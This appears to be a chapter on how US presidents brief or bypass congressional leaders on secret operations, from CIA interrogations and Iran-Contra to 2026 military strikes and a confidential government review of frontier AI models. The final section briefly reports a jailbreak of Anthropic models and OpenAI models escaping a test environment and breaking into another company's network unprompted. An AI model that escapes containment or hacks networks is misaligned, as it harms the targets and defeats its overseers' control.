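In October and November 2005, the CIA relaxed its secrecy to try to influence a bill on detainee treatment. At the direction of Vice President Dick Cheney's office, it briefed several Republican senators who were not on the intelligence committee. Harper's *Cheney Ran the CIA's Torture Briefings* (2009) relays a Washington Post report that Cheney personally oversaw at least four briefings. CIA officials had also been giving reporters classified information about the program to improve its image. Those disclosures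 make it hard to argue that the program was too sensitive to share with the rest of the intelligence committee.

The full Senate committee first heard about the techniques on September 6, 2006, a few hours before Bush announced the program to the public. By then, the CIA had detained 117 of the 119 people known to have been in its custody. JURIST's *Documents reveal CIA briefed lawmakers on enhanced interrogation techniques* (2010) reports that, according to documents released that year, the CIA briefed at least 68 members of Congress between 2001 and 2007. However, the CIA's own table names only 13 members whom it briefed on the techniques before September 2006.

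For the first three years the table lists only the Gang of Four, although the law called for telling at least the Gang of Eight about a covert action program like this one. The first Senate party leader listed is Bill Frist, in October 2005. Yet in a 2007 written statement to the Senate committee, CIA Director Michael Hayden said that all eight leaders had been "fully briefed" in 2002.

### Inaccurate claims and the CIA's defense

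The Senate Intelligence Committee judged many of the CIA's statements to Congress about the program inaccurate. Goss, as CIA director, testified in March 2006 that the program was "not a brutality" but "more of an art or a science." Hayden said that the CIA had held fewer than 100 people, when it had held at least 119. He also said that detainees always got at least 1,000 calories a day, although the CIA had no calorie requirement until May 2004.

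The most important claims were about whether the techniques worked. In February 2003 officials told Roberts that Abu Zubaydah and another detainee had known about ongoing terrorist operations, and stressed that the techniques had been important in getting that information. The committee found that neither man had provided usable intelligence on such plots, and that both had given significant information before the CIA used the techniques. It examined 20 of the CIA's most prominent success stories and found all of them "wrong in fundamental respects."

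The CIA (2013) rejected much of this. It said the program had produced unique intelligence that helped disrupt plots and save lives, though it took no position on whether other methods could have obtained the same information. It denied resisting oversight or deliberately misleading Congress, but admitted to a "limited number of misrepresentations and instances of imprecision." It also objected that the committee's staff had interviewed none of the people involved.

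Six Republican senators on the committee, including Chambliss and Burr, dissented from the study in *Minority Views*. MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014) quotes them as agreeing with John Brennan, who had called the study "not objective" and a "prosecutor's brief" shortly before he became CIA director.

The lack of interviews weakens the Senate Intelligence Committee study, especially on whether anyone meant to deceive. Emails can show that a statement was wrong without showing that the speaker knew it. But the CIA is partly to blame. Its destruction of the tapes led to a criminal investigation, and because its employees were in legal jeopardy, the CIA would not compel them to appear. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, explains this in her foreword to the study and adds that the staff drew on interviews by the CIA's inspector general.

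The CIA also argued that the finding of misrepresentation relied heavily on the committee's mistaken view that the program had produced no valuable intelligence. That may be fair for claims about foiled plots, but it doesn't explain why the CIA gave the wrong number of prisoners or said that all eight leaders had heard about the program in 2002.

### Turning briefings into support

The CIA used the briefings as evidence that the program was acceptable. In slides dated July 29, 2003, it made the case for continuing the program, including the point that it had "fully disclosed" the techniques to the leaders of both intelligence committees (CIA, 2003). The slides do not mention that Graham had asked for more oversight or that Harman had asked whether the president approved.

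The same argument appeared in a July 2007 Justice Department opinion on whether six techniques were lawful, which depended partly on whether they would "shock the conscience." The department's lawyers reasoned that Congress had endorsed the program by passing the Military Commissions Act in the fall of 2006. They relied on the CIA's assurance that, in classified briefings before the vote, no member had said that the program should stop or that the techniques were inappropriate.

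That was untrue, and here the evidence comes from records made at the time rather than from memory. On September 11, 2006, Senator John McCain told CIA officials that sleep deprivation and waterboarding were torture. When one CIA officer later asked another in an internal message whether McCain was on board, the other replied, "Not totally." On September 27, the day before the Senate voted, Feinstein wrote to Hayden that she could not see why the CIA had to keep the program going.

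In March 2007, after some senators had objected, Hayden told a group of European ambassadors that every member of the intelligence committees was now fully briefed. "This is America's program," he said. Other senators wrote to object in May, two months before the legal opinion.

The interrogation program shows how weak acquiescence can be as a legal argument. Members who had received secret briefings objected, in writing or in front of CIA officers, but the executive branch still counted them as silent. Their objections were also classified, so no outsider could correct the record.

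Congress voted against the program once all its members knew the outline. By February 2008, both chambers had passed a bill limiting the CIA to the interrogation methods in the Army Field Manual. On surveillance that year, by contrast, Congress authorized more than Bush had publicly admitted to doing. Bush vetoed the interrogation bill in March, and the House failed to override the veto. In May, the CIA told the Senate committee that the vetoed bill had had "no impact" on its interrogation policies. President Barack Obama banned the techniques by executive order in January 2009.

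## Cases in which briefed leaders kept the secret or changed the policy

In early 2011, President Barack Obama's officials began telling several congressional leaders about the operation against Osama bin Laden. The leaders kept quiet until American forces had killed him. Defenders of limited notification can also point to leaders who objected to something secret and apparently got their way, including Nancy Pelosi in 2004.

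### The bin Laden raid

American forces killed bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, at a house in Pakistan on May 1, 2011, Washington time. Fox News' *Top Lawmakers Kept in the Loop on UBL from Day One* reported the next day on who in Congress had known.

Mike Rogers, a Republican who had become chair of the House intelligence committee in January, seems to have known the longest. A senior government official said Rogers had heard about the operation "from day one on the job," about four months before the raid. Officials also briefed his committee's staff director. In the Senate, intelligence committee chair Dianne Feinstein received repeated briefings, and aides to Majority Leader Harry Reid said he had known for some time. Carl Levin, who chaired the Armed Services Committee and was not one of the eight, said he had known for some time too.

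These claims come mostly from unnamed officials and aides, and aides have some reason to make their bosses look well informed. Fox News does not say whether the other five members of the Gang of Eight knew. Obama gave the final order only at the end of April, so the early briefings probably covered the search for bin Laden and the options for reaching him.

The secret held, which matters because a leak could have given bin Laden time to escape. In 1980 President Jimmy Carter did not tell Congress about two rescue operations in Iran because he feared a leak. Rogers kept quiet although he had no partisan reason to protect Obama. His staff director's involvement suggests that a leader can have professional help without endangering an operation. Jay Rockefeller and Jane Harman had no such help when officials briefed them on warrantless surveillance.

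Congressional leaders have kept secrets more often than Fox News suggested when it called one instance of their silence "exceedingly rare." They kept the atomic bomb secret for 18 months, and Rockefeller kept his letter about surveillance in a sealed envelope for more than two years.

Snider's *The Agency and the Hill* describes one counterexample. House Speaker Newt Gingrich got $18 million for a covert action against Iran into the secret part of a 1995 intelligence bill. The press reported this within weeks, before President Bill Clinton had signed the bill, and Iran's parliament set up a $20 million fund to counter the covert action. Snider does not identify the leaker. People outside the Gang of Eight also had access to the bill, and Gingrich had already published an article calling for the overthrow of Iran's government.

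The raid is good evidence that presidents can safely tell leaders about an operation in advance, but they don't always do so. According to the Washington Examiner's *Rubio alerted Gang of Eight before Iran attack*, the eight heard nothing before the US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

The bin Laden raid is much weaker evidence of consent. Fox News does not report that anyone asked the leaders whether the raid should go ahead. They very likely approved of it, but this is an easy case because almost anyone in Congress would have approved of killing bin Laden.

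### Pelosi and the Iraqi election

Iraq was due to hold an election in January 2005, and President George W. Bush's administration worried that Iran was secretly funding some of the candidates. The administration considered a covert action to help candidates it preferred. Pelosi, who was one of the eight because she was House minority leader, said no.

Time's *How Much U.S. Help?* broke the story in September 2004. US officials told the magazine about a secret finding, written several months earlier, and said that lawmakers from both parties had raised questions about it. According to Rediff's summary of the Time report, *CIA's Iraq plan shot down* (2004), Pelosi "came unglued" when she learned of the plan and had strong words with National Security Adviser Condoleezza Rice by phone. A senior official hinted that the administration had scaled the plan back under pressure from Congress.

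Rice's spokesman, Sean McCormack, would not confirm that a finding existed, but he said on the record that the administration had adopted a policy against "covertly helping individual candidates for office." That policy is fairly narrow, since it doesn't obviously rule out secret help for a party or a get-out-the-vote group.

The New York Times returned to the story in July 2005, citing a dozen current and former officials. The Daily Star's *Bush approved, then scrapped plan to influence Iraq polls* (2005) relays the Times's account. In that account, Bush had either signed the finding or was about to when members of Congress objected, and he then rescinded the decision. Only one of the sources, a National Security Council spokesman, agreed to be named.

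The most detailed version is a column by David Ignatius of the Washington Post, copied in Moneyrunner's blog post *Bush's Lost Iraqi Election* (2007). Ignatius wrote that the CIA proposed spending about $20 million, with no ceiling, on moderate candidates, outreach to Sunni tribal leaders and other efforts against Iranian influence. Bush signed the finding in the fall of 2004, and officials briefed Pelosi and other senior members. Less than a week after he signed it, the CIA learned that the White House had withdrawn it. CIA officers in Baghdad had to ask Iraqi politicians to return any money they had received. The officers heard that the White House withdrew the finding because Rice agreed with Pelosi that the United States could not celebrate Iraqi democracy while secretly interfering in it.

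These accounts don't fully agree. Ignatius wrote that Bush signed the finding, while the Times could not establish whether he had. Time described a plan that by late September was already months old and had been scaled back, which is hard to reconcile with a finding that Bush signed and withdrew that fall. Nobody has published the finding or any record of what Pelosi said to Rice.

The journalist Seymour Hersh gave a less flattering account in a 2005 New Yorker article. According to NZ Herald's summary, he reported that the White House dropped the plan because of Pelosi's opposition but then tried to influence the election through operations "off the books." If Hersh is right, her objection led the White House to move the operation out of Congress's view. Harman said that this, if it happened, would violate the law on covert action, according to The Irish Times' *Bush backed covert election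 aid for Iraqi parties*.

Hersh relied on unidentified former officials, and the National Security Council denied his story. Its spokesperson said the administration had rescinded the proposal because of opposition in Congress, according to Democracy Now!'s *Sy Hersh Charges Bush Admin Interfered in Iraq Elecs* (2005). The White House had an obvious motive to say the plan was dead but less reason to credit Congress, so the spokesperson's explanation is decent evidence that the objections mattered.

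My best reading of the evidence would be too strong if it gave Pelosi sole credit.

Members of both parties had raised questions, and the president's advisers had debated the plan. If Ignatius is right about Rice, Pelosi won partly by persuading someone Bush trusted, which still counts as influence.

She may have been wrong. Time's *Democracy* called it naive for the United States to play fair in Iraq when it knew that Iran wasn't. But a leader can exercise good or bad judgment only if her judgment makes a difference, and here it seems to have done so.

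### Hoekstra's complaints

Representative Peter Hoekstra, a Michigan Republican and usually a close ally of the White House, chaired the House intelligence committee in 2006. On May 18 he sent Bush an angry letter on committee letterhead (House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, 2006). He had learned of "some alleged Intelligence Community activities" that nobody had described to his committee. If the allegations were true, he wrote, they might violate the law and were "a direct affront" to members who had supported the administration. He added that the Speaker shared his concerns.

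Hoekstra had heard about the programs from people inside the intelligence agencies. The Los Angeles Times' *Republican Complains of Secrecy* reports that he then asked for briefings on them by code name, which made it hard for officials to pretend not to know what he meant. This worked at least in part, since he said that July that officials had briefed him on at least one "major" activity. OODA Loop's *Hope for Oversight* (2006) quotes a New York Times report that intelligence officials had answered questions at two closed committee briefings, which "eased but not erased" members' concerns.

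The undisclosed programs were the last of three complaints in the letter. Hoekstra also objected to Bush's choices to run the CIA, especially Stephen Kappes as deputy director. He suspected Kappes of belonging to a group inside the agency that had undermined the administration. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists saw a "weird admixture of paranoia and pique" in the letter. Kappes got the job anyway. So Hoekstra obtained information his committee was already legally entitled to, but he failed to change the appointment, which was the president's decision.

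The episode also gives weak support to the case for secret briefings. Hoekstra had influence only because insiders told him what the official briefings had left out. Harman, the committee's senior Democrat, said Republicans had not shared their concerns with her side.

In May 2009, when Pelosi was saying she could have done little about the CIA's interrogations, Hoekstra said he had once got a policy changed by complaining to Bush. "This is nuts, this saying, 'I couldn't do anything,'" he told The Hill, in a remark that the Congressional Research Service reprints. Other Republicans also said their objections to classified programs had sometimes been effective, according to CQ Homeland Security's *Pelosi Controversy Suggests Changes to Congressional Briefings Are Due*.

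The Congressional Research Service's account does not identify the policy, so outsiders cannot check how important it was or why Bush changed it. There is no reason to think Hoekstra made it up, but he was a committee chair from the president's party, so his experience may be weak evidence of what a Democrat could have achieved. In an interview quoted in emptywheel's *Exclusive!! Pro-Torture Spooks Continue to Play Journalists for Chumps!!* (2009), Silvestre Reyes, the Democrat who chaired the committee in 2009, called the briefings "a one-way discussion" and said, "In the final analysis, they're going to do what they're going to do."

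### Why presidents back down

Snider, a former CIA inspector general, provides the best general evidence against Reyes. He writes that when the intelligence committees remain opposed to an operation after a full discussion, "most administrations will back off rather than push ahead." He adds that this has not happened very often, but often enough that presidents have to take the committees' concerns seriously.

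A direct appeal is the simplest way to influence a president. It takes little effort, keeps the secret, and can work within days, as Pelosi's call to Rice seems to have done. But it works only if someone in the White House is willing to listen. Rockefeller's letter to Dick Cheney, also a direct appeal, apparently got no reply.

Members can also threaten to cut off funding, at least for an operation that outlasts the CIA's contingency reserve. For the 1984 fiscal year, Congress capped funding for the Nicaraguan rebels known as the contras at $24 million and barred the CIA from using the reserve to make up any shortfall. That took legislation, though, and members knew what they were voting on because newspapers had been writing about the program for more than a year.

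The political risk of going ahead over members' objections may matter most. If an operation leaks or ends in disaster, the president will want to be able to say that Congress supported it, but members who objected beforehand can say they warned him. Snider also thinks the committees predict public reaction better than the administration's own experts do, so a sensible president might treat their opposition as useful information.

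Committee members exert some of this influence without objecting. According to Snider, the CIA knows what they are likely to dislike and tries to design its proposals accordingly.

His clearest example of open opposition concerns Manuel Noriega, the ruler of Panama. In 1988 President Ronald Reagan signed a finding that authorized the CIA to work with Panamanian officers to remove Noriega, by force if necessary. The finding barred the CIA from helping with an assassination but acknowledged that Noriega might die. The Senate committee voted 13 to 1 to have its chairman, David Boren, ask Reagan to withdraw the finding. The administration thought the committee was overreacting, but promised to warn Noriega if it learned that groups working with the CIA planned to assassinate him.

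That concession lasted only until the next year, when President George H. W. Bush told the committee that the understanding no longer applied and the committee backed off. When a coup against Noriega failed that October, National Security Adviser Brent Scowcroft went on television and blamed the committee's opposition and its funding cuts for hampering the administration. Members who oppose an operation can therefore suffer politically too.

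Other objections failed completely. In 1986 Lee Hamilton, who chaired the House intelligence committee, opposed a finding that authorized lethal aid to UNITA, a rebel group in Angola. He argued that covert action should support a policy the public understood, not change policy in secret. His committee backed an amendment to stop the aid until Congress had debated and approved it publicly. The House voted it down, 229 to 186, and the aid continued. Hamilton was able to get a vote, but a leader cannot get one on an operation that only eight members know about.

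Snider's conclusion is about full committees, so it should carry less weight when applied to the Gang of Eight. A committee that votes 13 to 1 has a collective position and staff who can follow up. The eight do not vote, so a president who hears different things from different leaders can pick the answer he likes.

### How far the cases reach

The public record probably understates how often briefed leaders succeed in changing policy. If a senator privately talks a president out of a foolish operation, there is no scandal to investigate and no inspector general's report later. Programs such as the CIA's interrogations attract attention because they went ahead.

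But the same secrecy hides failures. A leader may have objected to an operation that went ahead anyway and never came to light. Leaders who succeed also have a reason to mention it eventually, as Hoekstra did, while presidents have little reason to disclose objections they ignored. It seems fair to assume that there have been more successes than are publicly known, but not that they are typical.

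The known cases also differ from programs that run for years. The bin Laden raid was over in a night, and the Iraqi plan was tied to an election with a fixed date. Both were simple enough to explain in a short briefing, and the Iraqi plan was easy to abandon because it had barely started. A long-running program acquires staff, contractors and new activities that the leaders may not have heard about, and officials who have built their careers on it will resist giving it up. One well-timed phone call is unlikely to stop such a program, and the Noriega promise shows that even a successful objection may need defending again under the next president.

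A defender of the briefings could still argue that a leader's influence is enough for her agreement to count as consent, even though no statute gives her a veto. If presidents usually drop operations that leaders firmly oppose, a leader who lets one go ahead has passed up a real chance to stop it.

That argument is unconvincing because leaders cannot count on the president to heed their objections. When Pelosi called Rice, she could not have known whether she would get the plan withdrawn or receive a polite refusal. She had no power to refuse the plan herself, because the president decided how much weight to give her objection.

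## Cases in which leaders were told late, selectively or not at all

A president decides both whether a leader hears about an operation in time to object and how much weight to give the objection. Since 1980 presidents have sometimes told none of the eight until an operation was over or the press had exposed it. At other times they have told only some of the eight.

### The Iran arms sales

In the summer of 1985 Israel proposed selling missiles to Iran in return for the release of seven American hostages in Lebanon. President Ronald Reagan approved, although the United States had an arms embargo on Iran and his secretaries of state and defense repeatedly opposed the sales. According to *Excerpts of the Report of Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair* (1987), Reagan did not sign a finding or notify Congress. Israel shipped 504 antitank missiles in August and September,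 and one hostage was released. No hostages were released after it shipped 18 antiaircraft missiles in November. In December Reagan signed a finding that approved the November shipment after the fact. His national security adviser, John Poindexter, later destroyed the document because, he testified, it would have embarrassed the president.

On January 17, 1986, Reagan signed another finding to let the United States sell missiles directly to Iran. The Associated Press's *Text of Reagan 'Finding' That OKd Arms Sale* (1987) shows that he declared it "essential to limit prior notice" and directed the head of the CIA "to refrain from reporting this Finding to the Congress" until he said otherwise. The Gang of Eight clause of the 1980 act also contains the phrase "essential to limit prior notice", but Reagan did not tell the eight leaders either.

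Congress heard nothing for more than nine months after that finding, and for over a year after the first shipment. The Levin Center's *The Iran-Contra Affair* (2022) reports that Congress found out because a Lebanese magazine, *Ash Shiraa*, published the story on November 3, 1986. By then the United States had sold Iran another 1,500 antitank missiles, and a total of three hostages had been released.

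The administration said it had not told Congress because a leak could endanger the hostages. The congressional Iran-Contra committees' *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987) found no evidence for this in its chapter on the notice law. The hostages were valuable to their captors only while alive, and the administration had shared the secret with Iranian and Israeli officials, private businessmen, and an Iranian middleman who had failed several CIA lie detector tests. The committees concluded that officials kept Congress out because they expected it to object. This is an inference about motive, but it is hard to think of a better explanation for why officials trusted the middleman with the secret and not the Speaker of the House.

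White House staff also spent part of the profits on the contras, the Nicaraguan rebels, after Congress had cut off military aid to them. Reagan publicly denied knowing about this operation, so he could not have made the personal decision the law requires for withholding notice. Poindexter and his predecessor assured congressional committees that the staff were obeying the law. The investigating committees found that the failure to report the contra operation violated the notice law outright, while the delay in reporting the Iran operation "abused" the law's flexibility.

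### The legal theory behind the silence

Charles Cooper's Justice Department opinion is dated December 17, 1986, eleven months after the finding and six weeks after the magazine story. It defended a delay that Reagan had already chosen and that the public already knew about.

Cooper argued that a president is free to choose when to notify Congress. He relied heavily on *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), in which the Supreme Court called the president the "sole organ" of the government in foreign relations. He also cited a court case about a naval commander who bombarded a Nicaraguan town after violence against Americans there. He reasoned that if a president could order that without Congress, Reagan could take the milder steps in the Iran project.

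*Curtiss-Wright* is weaker support than it looks because it concerned an arms embargo that Congress had authorized, so the Court did not have to decide whether a president may act against a statute. Cooper acknowledged in a footnote that some people dismissed the opinion's famous passages for this reason, but he thought they were essential to the decision.

He also quoted John Jay, who argued in *The Federalist* that some informants would trust the president with a secret but not the Senate, "and still less" a large popular assembly. This is a good argument against briefing all of Congress, but a much weaker one against briefing eight people. Jay was also explaining how treaties would work, and those would still need the Senate's consent.

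Even some defenders of presidential power thought a general fear of leaks was not enough to justify withholding notice from Congress. A passage in the Reagan Library's files, apparently from the Republican minority's report on Iran-Contra, says a president may withhold notice in very rare cases. But because a president could raise the fear of leaks about every covert action, it says, that fear alone "would not be credible." The minority opposed a stricter law because it thought Congress would eventually find out about any operation and could then punish the president politically. Congress did find out about the Iran operation, through a magazine in Beirut.

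### The program Panetta disclosed in 2009

In June 2009 CIA Director Leon Panetta told both intelligence committees about a counterterrorism program that the agency had kept from Congress since 2001. He had run the CIA for four months before learning of the program, and he canceled it immediately. Newspapers soon reported that the program was meant to use small teams to kill or capture al-Qaeda leaders, and that Vice President Dick Cheney had told the CIA not to inform Congress.

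The CIA's defenders replied that the program had never got as far as an operation. This makes the silence less serious than in the Iran case, but it is a poor excuse, because the law also requires agencies to report significant activities they anticipate. The eight could not question the program or object to it until a new director, working for a new president, told them it existed.

### Different rules for military operations

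The recent disputes over notifying the Gang of Eight are about open military operations, which fall under other reporting laws. The covert action statute applies only when the government intends to hide its role, and President Donald Trump's administration publicly acknowledged each of the four operations described below. Jacobson (2026), in the fact-checking site PolitiFact, quotes the legal scholar Michael Glennon as saying the Venezuela raid "simply cannot fit" the definition of a covert operation.

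The War Powers Resolution of 1973, the main law on military operations, requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities and to report within 48 hours afterward. The president must end the operation within 60 days, or up to 90 in an emergency, unless Congress approves it. A separate law requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 48 hours of certain sensitive military operations.

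Neither law mentions the Gang of Eight. Briefing them before a major attack is a custom, and a president who skips it does not violate the covert action statute. Consulting nobody in Congress may violate the War Powers Resolution, but the courts have given little guidance on what it requires.

Congress has accepted some secrecy about military plans. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 1991 negotiators wrote that the intelligence committees do not routinely need the "operational details of military deployments." That is a good reason to withhold details such as which airfield bombers will use, but it hardly justifies withholding the decision to bomb a country.

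### Who heard what, 2020 to 2026

News reports and members' own statements give a fairly clear account of which of the eight were told, although much of it comes from unnamed sources.

| Operation | Republicans among the eight | Democrats among the eight |
|---|---|---|
| Killing of Qassem Soleimani, Jan. 2, 2020 | Unclear. Mitch McConnell got a briefing, but reports do not say when | No notice. All eight were due a briefing five days later |
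| Strikes on Iran, June 21, 2025 | All four had notice, but reports do not say how long | Chuck Schumer had just under an hour. Hakeem Jeffries, Mark Warner and Jim Himes heard afterward |
| Raid in Venezuela, Jan. 3, 2026 | No notice. Briefing two days later | No notice. Briefing two days later |
| Start of the Iran war, Feb. 28, 2026 | Briefing four days before, and calls the night before | The same, except that Himes reportedly missed the call |

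An American drone killed Soleimani, the commander of Iran's Quds Force, at Baghdad's airport. KVIA's *Top Democratic leaders kept in dark about Soleimani attack*, a CNN report, says that Speaker Nancy Pelosi spoke to Defense Secretary Mark Esper for about 13 minutes that night, hours after the strike. Senator Lindsey Graham, a Trump ally who was not one of the eight, knew much earlier, and the president told him before telling the Senate minority leader. Graham said he had heard about the possible strike during a visit to Florida, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Trump officials briefed Republicans on airstrike but kept Democrats in dark* (2020).

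On January 7 Esper said that only the Gang of Eight would see the most sensitive intelligence behind the Soleimani strike. Three days later Trump told Fox News that he believed Iran would have attacked four US embassies. FactCheck.org's *Trump Administration's Shifting Statements on Soleimani's Death* (2020) reports that Representative Adam Schiff, one of the eight, said nobody had mentioned four embassies in their briefings, and that Esper said he had seen no such intelligence either. Late briefings can therefore still be useful. These could not affect the strike, but they enabled Schiff to contradict the president's account of it.

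Reports conflict on when congressional leaders learned of the June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. CNN first reported that both Democratic party leaders heard only afterward. The correction in Ferris and Rimmer's *Trump administration briefed top Republicans before Iran strikes, but not some Democrats* states that officials had called Schumer at around 6 p.m. and told him that military action was imminent, but not in which country, and had tried several times to reach Jeffries. According to a CNN broadcast transcribed by Grabien, the top Republicans on both intelligence committees had early notice.

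Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said congressional leaders were told right after the planes left Iranian airspace, according to Punchbowl News. The Washington Examiner later wrote that the eight had no notice, which is roughly right for the group, but CNN's corrected account is more detailed, and the White House confirmed the part about Schumer. Two days after the strikes, Jeffries said he had still not been briefed and had received only "a so-called 'courtesy call,'" according to Axios' *Jeffries fumes at Trump for blindsiding Congress on Iran strikes* (2025).

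None of the eight had advance notice when American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela. Some members had heard about Venezuela in earlier briefings, but Representative Seth Moulton, a Democrat who was not one of the eight, said officials had answered no when members asked whether they planned to invade, send in troops or change the regime. "We have been briefed, we've just been completely lied to," he said, according to Arab News' *Democratic US lawmakers say they were misled on Venezuela, demand a plan*. If the plan changed after those briefings, as it may have, the answers were outdated rather than lies, but members would still have been relying on false information.

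The eight had their best notice before the Iran war. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and CIA Director John Ratcliffe briefed them on February 24, 2026. Michigan Public's *Iran strikes were launched without approval from Congress, deeply dividing lawmakers* (2026) reports that an official told NPR the briefing lasted an hour. Rubio then called them on the night of the attack and reached seven. The armed services committees were notified only after the strikes began.

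Even this briefing may have left out the most important fact. Hvylya, relaying a New York Times report, says that Rubio discussed the intelligence, the possible timing and a way for Iran to avoid an attack, but never mentioned that the goal now included removing Iran's leadership. NPR described the strikes as aimed at overthrowing the regime. If Rubio did leave this out, a leader who supported the strikes after the meeting had agreed to a much smaller war than the one that followed.

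The Democrats among the eight did not treat the briefing as a request for their agreement. Schumer said afterward that the administration "has to make its case to the American people," according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer says Trump administration must ‘make its case’ after Rubio briefing* (2026). Himes later said that everything he had heard, before and after the strikes, confirmed that this was a war of choice.

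Congress as a whole also disagreed with the president. In June both chambers adopted a resolution calling on Trump to end the war, according to Roll Call's *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran* (2026). The resolution was probably not binding, and the Senate rejected a binding version the next day. American strikes resumed in July. But members could vote on this war, which they could not have done if only eight of them had known about it.

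### The difference between the parties

Republicans clearly had better notice than Democrats in June 2025, and probably in January 2020. The October 2019 raid on the hideout of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, was similar. The Independent reports that Trump said afterward he had deliberately not told Pelosi and Schiff, whom he called security risks without giving evidence. KVIA reports that the White House had invited in a small group of congressional Republicans a few days earlier and told them an announcement was coming.

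The pattern has exceptions. McConnell, then the Senate majority leader, had no notice of the Baghdadi raid either and said he didn't mind. He added that President Barack Obama had not called him before the bin Laden raid, when McConnell was minority leader. In 2026 the administration treated the two parties' leaders almost equally, telling none of them about Venezuela and later briefing all of them about Iran.

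Telling only some of the eight damages a claim of consent more than telling none of them. A president who has told the Speaker and the Senate majority leader can more easily say that Congress agreed than one who has told nobody, because they are two of the most powerful people in Congress. But the best reason to treat the eight's agreement as evidence is that four of them come from the party opposed to the president. Leaving out the opposition removes the people most likely to object. The president is then talking only to political allies, who in June 2025 backed him within minutes of the announcement.

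### Would the eight leak?

Fear of leaks is the reason presidents give most often. Rubio said that Venezuela was "simply not the kind of mission" for advance notice because notice would have endangered the operation, according to Axios' *Trump faces quick criticism from Democrats over Maduro capture* (2026). Trump said, "We don't want leakers." The fear is reasonable because a warning to Maduro could have gotten American soldiers killed, so even a small chance of a leak mattered.

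The eight have a good but imperfect record of keeping secrets. In 1988 House Speaker Jim Wright told reporters that CIA officials had testified about provoking Nicaragua's government into overreacting to its opponents. In 2002 the press reported the contents of intercepted al-Qaeda messages soon after a closed hearing, and the Justice Department investigated Senator Richard Shelby, who was one of the eight. He denied being the source, and the Senate's ethics committee later dropped the matter. Neither case involved an upcoming military operation, and no publicly known leak from the eight has ruined one. This evidence is limited, because leakers are hard to identify and presidents have often withheld information from the eight.

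Whom else an administration told is a better test of whether it was worried about secrecy. Reagan's officials trusted the Iranian middleman. Trump told Graham about a possible strike on Soleimani and, according to a Daily Beast report relayed by Law & Crime, hinted to guests at his Florida club that something huge was coming. After the Venezuela raid, Trump said he had spoken to oil companies "before and after" it. Sen. Bennet's office (2026) published a letter arguing that this made the excuse about leaks unconvincing. If Trump's remark was accurate, the letter is right, because an oil executive has no better claim to the secret than the Senate minority leader and isn't subject to committee rules that punish leaks.

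Just over seven weeks after keeping the Venezuela raid from Congress for fear of leaks, the Trump administration told the same eight people about possible strikes on Iran, and the attack went ahead four days later. Trump had been openly threatening Iran, so it already had much more warning and a leak would have done less harm. But the comparison suggests that the president's choice depended more on the operation, and perhaps on the criticism after Venezuela, than on any fixed belief that the eight would talk.

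An administration can also reduce the risk of leaks by telling leaders very little, very late. In June 2025, the administration gave Schumer less than an hour's notice and did not name the country it was about to bomb. This left him with almost nothing to leak, but it also meant he could not have consented to bombing Iran.

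## The US government's confidential review of frontier AI models in 2026

A bombing campaign can't be hidden for long, so even the members of Congress who were not briefed on the Iran strikes soon learned of them. Decisions about AI are easier to hide. In 2026 the Trump administration began reviewing frontier models, the most capable AI models of the time, before companies released them. It held some back and asked several companies to stop research that might have weakened the encryption protecting the internet. The public learned of that request only in December, and it is still unclear what Congress knew.

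### A voluntary review and a forced withdrawal

Trump set up the review in June with Executive Order 14409. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order also disclaims any licensing requirement, so a company formally doesn't need the government's permission to release a model.

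Anthropic's experience that month made this hard to believe. On June 12 the Commerce Department directed the company to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive took effect immediately and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from the office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, explains that Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Within hours the company had turned off both models worldwide.

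The department cited a national security concern but did not disclose it. The concern was reportedly a narrow jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The department and Anthropic negotiated privately for eighteen days. Some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26, and the department lifted the controls on June 30. OpenAI also limited public access to its newest model, GPT-5.6, on June 26, after discussions with the administration.

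The department used export control powers that Congress had already delegated, so it did not need a new law. The Lawfare article calls the result a licensing system in practice, which seems right. A company that has watched a competitor's best products disappear within hours has good reason to cooperate with a voluntary review.

The review may extend beyond these cases. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models." He does not name the models, so some may be the ones already mentioned. He compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" and could not fully explain why officials kept it quiet, though he thought the government's caution about AI and encryption was smart.

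The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Some secrecy about test results makes sense, since publishing the details of a jailbreak would help others use it. That is a weaker reason for hiding the general standards a model must meet or which agency decides.

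### What senators asked

On August 3, Democratic senators Mark Warner, Adam Schiff, Kirsten Gillibrand, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly wrote to the administration about the review. Warner belonged to the Gang of Eight as vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. Schiff had been a member in 2020, when he contradicted Trump's account of the Soleimani strike.

The letter, which Office of Sen. Schiff (2026) published, contains nine requests. The most important ones asked the administration to explain:

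- what standards it used to decide that a model was dangerous enough to restrict
- which agencies and officials made the decisions, including what role the NSA had
- what legal authority it had for telling a company to change a model, even informally, when the company faced export controls if it refused
- how a company could present its own evidence or appeal

The senators objected to the secrecy and unpredictability of the process, not to the government reviewing models. In July, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into another company's network without being told to, and the senators wrote that the government "cannot be passive" about such capabilities. But they worried that customers who could lose access to an American model overnight would switch to Chinese ones, and reported that one Chinese lab's stock price had roughly doubled after the June withdrawal. They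 wanted Congress to write a public framework into law.

They also argued that when the executive branch uses powers delegated by Congress, it must "keep Congress fully apprised of its actions and procedures." Congress as a whole delegated the power over exports, so telling only a few leaders how officials were using it would not meet that standard.

The senators gave the administration 30 days to provide an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. If the administration was still refusing to release information two months after that deadline, the senators probably did not get the public explanation they wanted.

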